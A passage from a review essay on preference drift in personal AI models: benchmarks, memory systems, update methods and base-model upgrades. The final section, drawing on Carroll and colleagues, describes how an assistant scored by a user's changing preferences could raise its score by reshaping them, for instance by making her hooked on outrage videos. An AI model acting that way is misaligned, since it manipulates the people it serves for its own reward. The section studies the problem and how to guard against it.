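The base model's scores barely changed, so later abstracts were not much harder to write than earlier ones. The adapter trained on all periods lost 3.7 points and ended up scoring below the base model. Out-of-date texts may be the cause, but this adapter also appears to have been retrained on the oldest texts in every period, which could make it overfit them. On reviews, the same kind of adapter fell only from 31.0 to 30.6 and continued to score above the base model.

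Technical choices can affect a model's score more than any change between periods. Doubling the rank of the adapter trained on the current period, and so its number of weights, cut its score from 31.8 to 24.5 on a smaller set of 20 users.

*SPRInG*'s lead comes largely from retrieving old texts. Its average score for abstracts was 32.4 with the updated adapter alone, slightly above the 31.9 for an adapter trained on the current period. Adding the retrieved texts raised it to 35.0.

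Kim and Kim also simulated an extreme change, in which a user becomes somebody else. For 20 researchers, they replaced the texts from the third and fourth periods with those of another researcher chosen at random, then returned to the original researcher's texts in the fifth. *SPRInG*'s score never fell more than 0.7 points below its score on the original records. They see this as a sign that the method copes with abrupt shifts. But the method trained on the new person's texts before each test, so the result could mean that updating can work quickly or that the earlier texts didn't matter much. Testing a frozen adapter on the same switched records would help distinguish between these explanations.

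Even a frozen adapter would give only indirect evidence about preferences on these tasks. A researcher with more than 500 publications probably didn't write every abstract, and a change in style may come from a new co-author. The periods are also parts of each person's record rather than fixed lengths of time, so one person's period may last much longer than another's.

### Changes in people and changes in items

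Researchers who build recommenders have worked on ageing for much longer, and their models have to deal with changes in the items as well. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009), Koren added time to models of the 100 million film ratings that Netflix had released for a prediction competition. Somewhat simplified, the model predicts user u's rating of film i at time t as:

rating = μ + b_i + b_i,period + b_u + α_u × d_u(t) + b_u,day + q_i · p_u(t)

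The average of all ratings is μ. The next two terms give the film's usual level and how far it rises or falls in a particular period of about ten weeks. The three terms after that give the user's usual generosity, a gradual trend in that generosity, and an adjustment for a single day. In the last term, q_i describes the film and p_u(t) describes the user's tastes, which can also change.

Koren first tested the model without the last term, adding one kind of change at a time. The typical error (root mean squared error, in stars) started at about 0.980. Letting films change lowered it by 0.003, and letting users change gradually lowered it by another 0.004. Adjusting for single days lowered it by a further 0.013, more than the other two combined. A single day's ratings can be unusual because the user is in a bad mood or somebody else in the household is using the account. Neither is preference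 drift, and adjusting for one day does not help predict ratings on a later day.

In these tests, a change in a user also meant only a change in how generously she rated films overall, which affects her predicted star ratings but not which of two films she prefers. Among models that also included users' tastes, one that allowed for time had an error of about 0.880, about 1.3% lower than the 0.891 of a similar model that didn't. This difference is the benefit of modelling change in films and users together, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a frozen model would lose.

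Newer recommender studies test frozen models directly, but their results don't separate the two kinds of change. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* tests one model of all users over three years, during which people's tastes and the items available to recommend may both have changed.

A developer can separate these causes by testing the frozen model on both old and new items. Suppose Ana's model predicts 76% of her choices now. A year later, it predicts 72% of her choices between the same items and 66% between new ones. If she is as consistent as before, about 4 points of the loss come from changes in Ana and the other 6 from the new items. The developer would try to recover those 6 points with better features, because the model may still describe Ana's taste correctly while its features miss what she likes in items unlike those it was trained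 on.

Another approach is to compare people who seem to change a lot with people who seem to change little, but the results so far are hard to interpret. If drift in people's tastes makes models less accurate, a recommender that tracks changes should have its largest advantage among the people who change most. Bae found that his time-aware recommender ranked items better than the alternatives for the quarter of users with the highest drift scores, but also for the quarter with the lowest. For the half in between, an existing recommender called UniSRec did better on every measure. Bae's drift score is high for anyone who buys many kinds of product, so the comparison may be weak evidence about changing tastes.

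### Is there a general rate of decay?

None of these studies supports a general rate at which personal models lose accuracy. Keswani and colleagues have the most relevant data, but estimates for longer periods depend almost entirely on the curve used to extend them. For the least stable group, error rose by about 4 points in eight days. A straight line would extend that to more than 150 points in a year, which is impossible. Their logarithmic curve would add only 4 or 5 more points by the end of the year, assuming the person kept answering questions at the same pace. If fatigue caused the rise, the loss from ageing may be zero.

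A rate of accuracy loss measured for one model also wouldn't apply to another, even if the people changed equally fast. If a share d of someone's preferences between pairs of options reverses, regardless of whether the model predicted them correctly, a model with accuracy a loses d × (2a − 1). When 10% of preferences reverse, a model that was right 90% of the time loses 8 points, one that was right 76% of the time loses about 5, and one that was right 60% of the time loses only 2. The weakest model appears to age most slowly because its accuracy was already closest to chance.

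People's interests change at different speeds. In the blended social media histories that Jiang and colleagues analysed, most sustained interests stayed strong over a month, but some faded. If a developer halves the weight of old evidence every ten days, evidence of an interest counts for an eighth of its original weight after 30 days. That may be about right for a fading interest. It also works for a steady interest that the user shows every few days, because new evidence replaces the old. But the model would lose most of its evidence for a lasting interest that shows up only once every few months.

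Simulations can't show how quickly a personal model loses accuracy, because the researcher decides how fast the simulated users change. *PEARL* (2026), which presents a method for selectively forgetting outdated preferences, simulates users and shifts the preferences of about 75% of them towards their opposites over three rounds of training, then holds them fixed for seven more. It rejects continuous change as unrealistic, on the grounds that real preferences settle after a period of transition. That may be true of many preferences, but the simulation assumes it, and a round of training doesn't correspond to any number of weeks or months.

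Using the Netflix data, Koren predicted a person's rating of a film from their ratings of similar films, giving older ratings exponentially less weight. He applied the same decay rate to all ratings and tested different rates. Predictions improved as the decay slowed and were best with no decay at all, even though users' ratings in the same data changed over time.

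## Does reading a user's full history keep an assistant up to date?

An assistant that reads the user's past conversations each time it answers needs no retraining, and Du and colleagues call this approach immediately updateable. But if Ana mentions a new job without saying how it has changed what she wants, the model still has to infer the change. Li and colleagues' benchmark, HorizonBench, tests whether models make such inferences.

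### Six months of conversation around an unstated change

Real chat logs don't record when a preference changed or why, so Li and colleagues first generate a sequence of preferences for a simulated user, then have a language model write conversations that fit it. The preferences are linked, so one event can change several at once. For example, a new diet can also affect which restaurants the user likes.

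Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a setting based on a survey of 160 people. When it does, a language model writes the event and new values for two to five linked preferences. The user then mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences. She may express them later, so some histories contain more evidence of the change than others. A six-month history averages about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens.

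For each question, the model under test reads the history and picks, from five replies, the one that best suits the user now. Each reply reflects a different value of the same preference. If that preference has changed, one of the wrong replies reflects the value the user originally expressed. Picking that reply, rather than another wrong one, suggests that the model is relying on an outdated preference. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% would fall on the outdated one.

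One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a break-up in September, she tells the assistant she wants someone to listen, and she responds warmly to an image of artisans restoring a mural. The generator records that she likes emotional support in the form of stories. Her restaurant has a fire in October, she wins a national heritage award in November, and that month the record changes from stories to step-by-step plans. In December, on the eve of a radio debate about rezoning her block, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The five replies offer:

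- a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall (the outdated preference)
- three steps for the debate (the correct answer)
- questions to reflect on
- a list of quick tips
- sympathy and a moment to breathe

The three steps are a sensible choice, though perhaps because she opened the conversation by asking for a game plan rather than because she has changed. She might still want stories after another break-up, in which case her preference would depend on the situation. The question counts as a preference change because the generator recorded one.

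### A small gap on very hard questions

Li and colleagues kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without the full history. That left 4,245 of 45,006 candidates, 59% of them about changed preferences. They then tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

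Scores can fall that low because of the filter. A model that ignored the history and chose the same answers as the five filtering models would get every question wrong. The scores therefore measure performance on deliberately difficult questions, not how often an assistant would misjudge its user in normal use.

All 25 models were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average difference was small (25.1% versus 27.9%). Since the models failed on nearly three-quarters of the questions where nothing had changed, missed changes can't be their main problem.

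The length of the history does not explain most of the failures either. Li and colleagues also generated shorter histories in which the user had last expressed the preference within two weeks of the question. Accuracy on unchanged preferences was only 31.4% with these histories, compared with 28.9% in the comparison set. The accuracy gap between changed and unchanged preferences widened to 5.7 points, although only 233 of these questions involved a change.

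Outdated replies made up an average of 29.2% of errors on the main benchmark. At about 75 errors per 100 questions on changed preferences, that is roughly three more outdated replies per 100 questions than if the errors were evenly spread. The share varied widely depending on which of the three language models generated the data.

| Generator | Questions | Changed minus unchanged accuracy | Outdated replies as a share of errors |
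| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 981 | −2.9 points | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | −2.8 points | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | −2.5 points | 24.6% |

Nearly all of the excess comes from o3's questions, which are less than a quarter of the total. On the other two sets, the models chose the outdated reply about as often as any other wrong one.

However, models may favour old preferences more than the results under the strict filter suggest. When Li and colleagues required only three of the five filtering models to fail, average accuracy rose to 38.9%, and outdated replies made up 54.3% of errors. The strict filter tends to select questions with a wrong reply that models choose even without the history. Models probably choose that reply in some cases where they would otherwise choose the outdated one.

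### Giving the model only the relevant conversations

Li and colleagues ran a separate test on two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For each of 200 questions about changed preferences, they kept only the past conversations that expressed the old preference, mentioned the event or later expressed the new preference. This cut the median input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user states her new preference.

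| Input | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: outdated reply | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: outdated reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Forgetting is not a good explanation for the models' errors here. Removing the thousands of irrelevant messages improved neither model, though it should have helped if the models were losing the relevant ones among them.

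Adding a sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon, which suggests that the models had failed to infer the change. On the 109 questions where the life event had been the only evidence, the added sentence raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 20.2% to 46.8% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 51.4% to 63.3%. A paraphrase that never named the new value helped both models almost as much.

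Part of Gemini 4 Argon's gain may have another cause. As a control, Li and colleagues added a sentence in which the user says she cleared out her email inbox after the event. This made little difference to GPT-6 Astra but raised Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy by 4.6 points, nearly half the gain from the informative sentence. The control sentence also mentions the event again, so it may simply have drawn the model's attention to it. The effect could also be chance, since its 95% interval runs from 0 to 9.2 points.

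When the user stated the change outright, GPT-6 Astra still got 51% of questions wrong and Gemini 4 Argon 31%. About half of those errors were the outdated reply. A failure to infer the change can't explain these errors, because the answer was in the prompt.

### Could a person infer the change?

Some of the remaining errors may come from the questions themselves. For 60 questions, Li and colleagues showed three annotators the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event, and had them choose which of five values described the user afterwards. The majority choice matched the generator's on 86.7% of questions, and all three annotators matched it on 70%.

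This shows that the intended change usually follows from the event, but the annotators had a much easier task than the models. They read one conversation, were told which preference was relevant, and chose between short labels. Every question also involved a real change, so they never had to decide whether an event had changed anything, as an assistant must. Under the generator's own settings, 85% of life events leave preferences unchanged.

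The replies don't always express the intended value clearly either. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read single replies without any history, they named the value the generator had recorded for about 82% of them. Someone who inferred changes as well as the annotators and recognised values as well as these models would pick the correct reply about 71% of the time (0.867 × 0.82), assuming the two kinds of error were independent. The best achievable score may be higher, because comparing five replies side by side is probably easier than labelling one alone. Even so, Gemini 4 Argon's 63.5% could be much closer to the best achievable score than it looks.

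Faulty questions are a less likely explanation for GPT-6 Astra's low score. On the 42 questions that all three annotators answered as intended, the model scored 33.3% with the full history, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2%.

Agreement between annotators and the generator also doesn't show that real people change in this way. The generator, a language model, invented the heritage award, and the annotators judged how it would plausibly change someone's preferences. Neither step involved observing anyone who had received such an award.

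### Why retrieval misses the event

Assistants often can't read a user's full history, so many retrieve a few relevant passages. Li and colleagues tested this on the questions about changed preferences, giving each model ten turns from the history. One method, BM25, looks for turns that share words with the question. Two others compare numerical representations of meaning, and a fourth takes the ten most recent turns. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% with the full history to between 40% and 43%, depending on the method. The four other models also did worse with every method.

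Searching by similarity fails because the event and the question have little in common on the surface. A search based on Mei Ling's request for confidence would probably find earlier requests for encouragement rather than her award. BM25 found the conversation about the event for only 18.5% of questions, while choosing turns at random found it for 22.1%. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a way of managing outdated memories, notes that an old memory can also stay highly relevant to a question after it has stopped being true, so the system keeps retrieving it.

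Li and colleagues' annotators usually found the answer in one well-chosen conversation, so their conclusion that no selection from the history can supply evidence the history states only implicitly goes too far. But models given only the relevant conversations could still draw the wrong conclusion, so finding the right passage isn't enough.

Writing notes in advance didn't solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon wrote up to 400 words of notes from the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any changed preference and its cause. They scored 21.5% and 42.0% when answering from these notes, compared with 27.0% and 58.0% when reading the conversations. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% using Mem0, which builds up memories as conversations arrive. It scored 19.3% with the full history, so it may have been too weak at the task for better memories to make much difference.

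Memory systems also miss information that users have given them. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) tested recall, reasoning and recommendations separately on *Memora*, a benchmark of simulated conversations over one week to three months. For each task, the researchers examined 25 errors made by the best memory system. Incomplete retrieval caused 18 of the recall errors, as when a project summary left out collaborators whom the user had added later. In 16 of the recommendation errors, the system had kept using outdated preferences.

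Memory systems relied more on outdated information as histories grew longer. Uddin and colleagues subtract points for this in their scoring, on a scale that totals 300 points across three tasks. The average deduction for memory systems rose from 18.2 points after a week to 29.5 after three months. For language models reading the conversations directly, it fell from 32.6 to 17.8. Uddin and colleagues attribute this fall to missing information, since the longest histories no longer fitted in the prompt and the models could not read them in full.

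### Noticing a change without acting on it

A model can recognise that something has changed and still give advice based on the old situation. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios to test the two abilities separately. In one of their examples, a user says that he cycles to work every day and months later mentions that he has broken his leg. He never says that he has stopped cycling. Each scenario has three test questions:

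- one asks directly whether the old information is still true
- one takes the old information for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for a bike the user rides every day
- one asks for practical help, such as a commuting plan, without mentioning the old or new information

Some changes directly replace an old fact, as when a user from Seattle sets up utilities in a new Portland apartment. Others, like the broken leg, affect a related fact. The table shows results for the best language model tested and for CUPMem, the memory system that Chao and colleagues propose.

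| Test question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, connected fact | CUPMem, same fact | CUPMem, connected fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks whether the old fact is still true | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Asks for practical help | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score was 55.2%. It usually identified outdated facts when asked about them directly, so it could find the new information and infer that the old fact no longer held. It used the new information less reliably when asked for practical help.

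The low scores on the second type of question are more ambiguous. If someone asks for a maintenance plan because he rides every day, the request itself is recent evidence that he is cycling again. Going along with the request may sometimes be reasonable, although a good assistant would probably check first.

Whenever new information arrives, CUPMem looks for outdated memories, including those about connected facts, and marks them before anyone asks a question. With the small GPT-4o-mini model, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of its advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro came from rejecting false assumptions, and it did worse on requests for practical help. Marking a memory as outdated doesn't ensure that the model will use the new information.

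LightMem, an existing memory system, has the same problem. On requests for practical help, it retrieved the new information in 67.8% of cases, but its answers failed in 78.6% of those cases. It used GPT-4o-mini, so a stronger model might have done better with the same memories.

STALE gives clearer evidence about inference than HorizonBench in one respect, because a broken leg rules out cycling more firmly than an award rules out a taste for stories. But it mostly tests changes in circumstances rather than preferences. The man with the broken leg may still like cycling and want his old commute back in three months. Every scenario contains a change, so STALE also doesn't measure how often a model discards information that is still correct.

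### When the user states the change

Inferring preferences is not the only difficulty, because a model can go wrong even when the user announces each new preference. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with dialogues about meals, music and learning styles. In one, a user switches from visual learning to reading and later adds that visual learning is no longer current. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still answered "visual".

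In a simpler test, Guo and colleagues repeatedly assigned new values to the same variable and asked for the latest one. In 331 of its 333 failures, Qwen2.5-7B returned an old value. The model still had the new information. In the preference dialogues, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal state. When the model gave an old answer, the classifier still assigned the correct value an average probability of 84.8%.

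The researchers explain this as a competition for attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights earlier parts of its input. In a simplified version of their account, the current value has an attention score s points above each of k equally strong old values. Its share of the attention among them is:

share = e^s / (e^s + k)

With a lead of 2 points, the current value gets 88% of the attention against one old value, 42% against ten and 10% against 64. So the more often a user changes her mind, the harder it is for the model to select her latest preference, even if she states it clearly every time. This model has only one layer, so it illustrates how the error can happen but does not predict how often a real assistant will make it.

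Repeating the current value just before the question helps some models more than others. When Guo and colleagues did this, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 38% to 88% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 42% to 65%.

Newer models handle simple explicit updates much better. After 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. The remaining failures involve complicated histories. Guo and colleagues gave models all the rules and had them track parcels through logs of 2,048 operations. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly. Following a user's changing tastes rarely requires that much bookkeeping, so the parcel results are weak evidence of how models handle everyday preferences.

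Multiple-choice tests can also understate how often a model relies on old preferences. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* introduced a benchmark of 2,000 dialogues in which models must disregard some earlier information. When Guo and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on its questions about changing preferences, the model was about as accurate with free answers as with multiple choice. But old preferences made up 82.1% of its errors in free answers, compared with 29.4% in multiple choice. HorizonBench uses multiple choice, so its 29.2% may understate how often an assistant would rely on old preferences when writing its own replies. The comparison comes from one small model, and running HorizonBench's questions with free answers on larger models would show whether it holds for them.

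## How should a personal model be updated, and which changes should it follow?

A model that relies on old answers will eventually be wrong about some people, but old answers are also most of the evidence it has about anyone, so discarding them makes its estimates noisier. How many to keep depends on how fast the person's preferences change and how inconsistently she answers.

### How many old answers to keep

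Suppose Ana regularly rates how much detail she wants in replies. Between ratings, her true preference changes by a small random amount with variance τ². Each rating also contains an independent error with variance σ². The model estimates her current preference by averaging her last n ratings.

The errors in her ratings partly cancel, which leaves a variance of σ²/n. But the older ratings also miss whatever has changed since she gave them. Her latest step is missing from n − 1 of the n ratings, the step before it from n − 2, and so on. Together, the missing steps add:

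τ² × [(n − 1)² + (n − 2)² + … + 1²] / n² ≈ τ²n/3

The expected squared error is therefore about σ²/n + τ²n/3. A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second, and the total is smallest when the two are equal, at n = √3 × σ/τ. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the best window is about 17 ratings. The table gives the exact errors for these values.

| Ratings averaged | Error from inconsistency | Error from outdated ratings | Total |
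| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.012 | 0.212 |
| 17 | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.111 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.128 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.328 | 0.338 |

Averaging 100 ratings roughly triples the error, even though the model uses almost six times as much data. Halving or doubling the window raises the error by only about 25%, so the window doesn't have to be exact.

The best window also depends on how often Ana gives ratings. If she rates twice as often, her preference changes less between ratings, so the best window grows to about 24 ratings but covers a shorter period.

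When a person has given few answers, there is usually no reason to discard any of them. With only 15 ratings, the best window is longer than the whole record unless τ is more than about 12% of σ. This may partly explain why Koren's film predictions were best when old ratings kept their full weight.

### Gradual, abrupt and recurring change

Recency weighting replaces the sharp cut-off with weights that fall steadily with age. After each rating, the model moves its estimate a fixed fraction α of the way towards the new value:

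new estimate = old estimate + α × (new rating − old estimate)

With α = 0.1, a rating's weight halves after about seven newer ones. For the gradual drift described above, the best α is close to τ/σ, which is also 0.1. The error is then 0.095, compared with 0.111 for the best window.

Both methods respond slowly to an abrupt change. Suppose Ana's preference stays at +1 for a long time and then flips to −1. The average of her last 17 ratings changes sign after about nine new ratings, and the recency-weighted estimate does so after about seven.

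Change detection can be faster. A detector continually compares how well the old preference and a new one fit Ana's recent ratings. If it signals a change only once the new preference fits 1,000 times better, it needs about four ratings on average to detect the flip. When nothing has changed, it raises a false alarm less than once in 1,000 ratings on average. Unlike the drift score in *SPRInG*, which always selects the top 30% of new texts, a detector can find no change.

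The task is easy in this example because the change is large and the detector is given the value the preference would change to. For a flip from +0.2 to −0.2, the same detector would need about 80 ratings, while a recency-weighted average would adapt much sooner.

Changes in preference also take longer to detect in people who answer inconsistently. If Ana answers a repeated comparison wrongly 8% of the time, three contradictions in a row are over 1,000 times as probable under a reversed preference as under the old one. If her error rate is 30%, it takes nine contradictions in a row to pass that ratio. After detecting a change, the developer should reset only the preference concerned, because a new taste in replies is weak evidence about Ana's taste in music.

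Neither approach suits recurring change. A model that forgets old answers has to relearn every summer that someone likes iced drinks. It would do better to keep both the summer and winter preferences and use the season to choose between them. Similarly, if someone wants short replies in meetings and long ones in design reviews, the model would do better to keep both preferences and choose by setting.

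Hossain and colleagues' CAPTURE system can store a new preference with a limited scope instead of overwriting the old one. It also uses different decay rates for stable, contextual and transient preferences, with half-lives of about 69, 7 and 1.4 days. When the system learned these rates itself, the rates converged towards a single value, and it followed 3.1 percentage points fewer of the genuine changes. Even the slowest rate is too fast for yearly habits because, before a learned adjustment, a belief that goes unconfirmed for nine months keeps only about 7% of its original confidence.

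CAPTURE holds doubtful claims in quarantine, where they can't affect replies. If nothing confirms a claim within about 14 days, the system drops it. Hossain and colleagues compared this approach with simpler ones on simulated conversations that included false signs of change, such as sarcasm, typos and weak evidence.

| Method | Genuine changes followed | False changes accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
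| Uses the full history | 73.4% | 31.5% |
| Favours recent evidence | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Filters evidence by its source | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Favouring recent evidence picked up the most genuine changes but also the most false ones. CAPTURE's figures probably overstate how well it works, because it learned from labelled conversations made by the same generator as the test. A baseline trained on the same labels came within 2.2 points of it on overall reply quality.

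### When to ask

A system can also ask the user whether her preference has changed. Hossain and colleagues express the burden of a question as a fraction of the harm of a mistake. They show that asking is worthwhile when this fraction plus the chance of a misleading answer is lower than the chance of a mistake without asking. If the system would be wrong 30% of the time without asking and Ana's answer would mislead it 10% of the time, it should ask only if the interruption is less than a fifth as bad as a mistake.

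A system can learn about an abrupt change by asking Ana one question instead of waiting for several choices that contradict its model. Asking "Is this just for today?" can also reveal that a change is temporary or recurring. Questions help less with gradual change, which Ana may not have noticed herself. CAPTURE asks at most about one question in every twelve interactions.

The question may also affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when a question gives its survival rate rather than the equivalent death rate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether developers could use this effect by training people, or by rewording the question "Which path do you prefer?", to move their answers towards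 a mathematical model that the researchers chose in advance. This may make the answers more predictable but less informative about what people wanted before they were asked.

### Updating for some users can harm others

When users share a model, new data from some of them can make it worse for the rest. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *An Efficient LLM-based Evolutional Recommendation with Locate-Forget-Update Paradigm*, using Amazon purchases of beauty products and toys. Their recommenders used a language model with an adapter trained on all users' purchases, and had to pick a customer's next purchase from 30 products. About 700 of the 15,139 beauty customers had new purchases at each update.

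The table gives the share of correct first choices for one of the four language-model recommenders they tested.

| Update | Beauty, users with new purchases | Beauty, all users | Toys, users with new purchases | Toys, all users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.7% | 36.1% | 33.9% | 32.1% |
| Fine-tuning on new data only | 44.1% | 35.6% | 33.4% | 30.6% |
| Retraining on all data | 43.8% | 37.2% | 36.7% | 32.9% |
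| Elastic weight consolidation | 43.7% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 32.6% |
| EvoRec | 46.0% | 37.8% | 38.7% | 33.6% |

Fine-tuning lowered overall accuracy for all four recommenders on both datasets. In the beauty results above, it gave about 10 more correct predictions for the 700 customers with new purchases and about 80 fewer for the other 14,400. On the toys dataset, it didn't help even the customers whose data it used.

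Retraining on all the data avoided making predictions worse for other users but took much more computation. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier predictions, also protected other users, but it helped active users little or no more than fine-tuning did.

EvoRec, the researchers' own method, locates the layers whose internal state changes most when the model processes a user's new purchases. It then discards the old purchases that seem least relevant and updates only those layers, which hold about 30% of the adapter's weights. A penalty keeps the model's predictions for inactive users close to what they were before the update.

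Choosing the right layers seems to matter more than forgetting old purchases. When Liu and colleagues picked the layers at random, accuracy for active beauty customers fell from 46.0% to 43.9%, while keeping all old purchases lowered it only to 45.1%. With a simpler model selecting the purchases to discard, forgetting did not help these customers.

These results concern customers who bought something new, but their tastes may not have changed. Liu and colleagues treat all other customers' preferences as stable and test the model on purchases those customers made before the update. The fall in accuracy shows that the model lost some of what it had learned about them, but some of their tastes may also have changed.

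Giving each person a separate adapter prevents one user's data from overwriting what the model has learned about another, but a person's new answers can still overwrite their own older preferences. In systems that store a few weights per person, those weights can become outdated when the developer updates the shared features. If a feature that used to measure formality now also responds to length, Ana's old weight applies to both, and the developer has to refit it.

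### Replacing the base model

An adapter depends even more closely on the model beneath it, because it consists of corrections to particular weight matrices. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a phone's maker replaces that model. Apple's on-device model, for example, changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026.

One tested upgrade, from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, reduces the number of layers from 28 to 24 and replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with a different kind, which leaves many of the old corrections with nothing to attach to. In another case, the new model had the same structure but different weights. The old adapter still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points and 23% of the previously correct answers became wrong.

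Heirloom transfers the old model's behaviour instead of its weights. Before the phone removes the old personal model, it uses that model to assign a probability to each possible answer for the user's stored items, such as film descriptions. The phone then trains a new adapter to reproduce those probabilities, so it doesn't need the user's original answers. The results below are for 19 people, and the model had to predict each person's choice among 15 film tags.

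| Upgrade | Old personal model | New model, no personal data | Heirloom | Retrained on the user's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 54.3% | 38.9% | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9% | 46.7% | 59.5% | 61.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0% | 43.3% | 56.7% | 57.2% |

Starting again without personal data lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points, while Heirloom kept average accuracy about level. Heirloom's result depended on the old personal model. When the researchers used a non-personal model to label the same films, accuracy ended up 11 to 15 points below the old level.

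Even so, between 13% and 15% of previously correct film tags became wrong, although some wrong ones became right. On a product-rating task, the phone kept 128 of each user's 450 reviews, and 67 of 100 users got a less accurate model than before, though the average loss was only 0.9 points. For writing headlines, retraining on users' own headlines worked clearly better than copying the old model's headlines.

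Heirloom also preserves outdated preferences. Chen and colleagues found that it tends to keep the old model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, whereas retraining fixes more of the mistakes. If Ana's adapter is a year out of date, the transferred one will be too. Deleting her original answers protects her privacy, but the developer then can't give the recent ones more weight. The researchers couldn't measure how serious this problem is, because their data had no usable dates and they split each person's history at random.

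Preferences stored as text are easier to carry over because the new model can read the same profile or past choices, but it may not use them as well. In the film task, new models shown eight of the user's labelled films scored 6 to 15 points below the old personal model.

### Which version of a person should the model follow?

These methods can make a model follow changes quickly or slowly, but a developer also has to decide which changes it should follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, a woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

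The case for following her latest preference is that she is the one who will eat the meal, and she knows things about her present situation that she couldn't have known earlier. An assistant that overrules her also treats an adult as though she can't decide for herself. This argument is weaker if she is exhausted or very hungry. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which hunger changed how impatient people were, and people who had planned to wait for a larger reward took a smaller one once it was close.

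Alice may have given the earlier instruction because she expected to be tempted. If the assistant always follows her latest request, it can't help her keep a commitment. But her health may have improved, or she may have tried the diet for months and decided it isn't worth it. An assistant that keeps enforcing the old instruction would then ignore what she has learned.

A third option is to follow what Alice would endorse if she were rested, well informed and thinking about her life as a whole. This avoids automatically favouring her earlier or later instruction. However, nobody can observe that preference directly, and an assistant that guesses it wrongly could override both of her instructions with one she never gave.

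The same difficulty arises with the participants in the kidney study who came to rely on fewer patient features. Keswani and colleagues point out that a model should give more weight to these participants' earlier answers, when they considered everything, if they were getting tired, but to their later answers if they were working out what mattered to them. For participants who kept using many features inconsistently, they suggest either collecting more answers until the preferences settle or showing people where their answers contradict each other.

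### When the system can change what people want

The choice matters more when the system can influence the preferences it is meant to satisfy. A model that only predicts Ana's choices isn't rewarded for changing them. But if an assistant uses that model's scores to decide what to show her over several weeks, it can get high scores by making her easier to please.

Carroll and colleagues represent this by making preferences part of the situation. At each step t, the person is in a state θ_t, which determines how she scores the system's action a_t. The action can affect both the world and her next state. A definition of good behaviour must then specify whose scores count. Leaving the state of the world out of the notation, three of their eight definitions are:

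- initial reward, the sum of R(a_t) as scored by θ_0, the person at the start
- real-time reward, the sum of R(a_t) as scored by θ_t, the person at each moment
- final reward, the sum of R(a_t) as scored by θ_H, the person at the end

They also propose a cautious rule called ParetoUD, which allows an action only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would find it at least as good as doing nothing. The system then picks an allowed action for which no other allowed action would be better for one version without being worse for another.

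An invented example shows how these definitions can conflict. An assistant chooses one kind of content to show Ana for two weeks. She starts out liking documentaries. A week of drama would make her a drama fan, and a week of outrage videos would get her hooked on them. The other options don't change her. The table shows the score per week from each version of Ana.

| Option | Ana at the start | Ana as a drama fan | Ana hooked on outrage |
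| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentaries | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Drama | 1 | 6 | −1 |
| Outrage videos | −4 | −4 | 10 |
| Local event listings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Documentaries score highest under Ana's original preferences, with a total of 3 + 3 = 6. Drama scores highest under real-time reward, because she gives the first week 1 and the second week 6, for a total of 7, while outrage videos total −4 + 10 = 6. Outrage videos score highest under final reward, because Ana, once hooked, gives both weeks 10. ParetoUD selects the event listings, the only option besides doing nothing that no version of Ana objects to.

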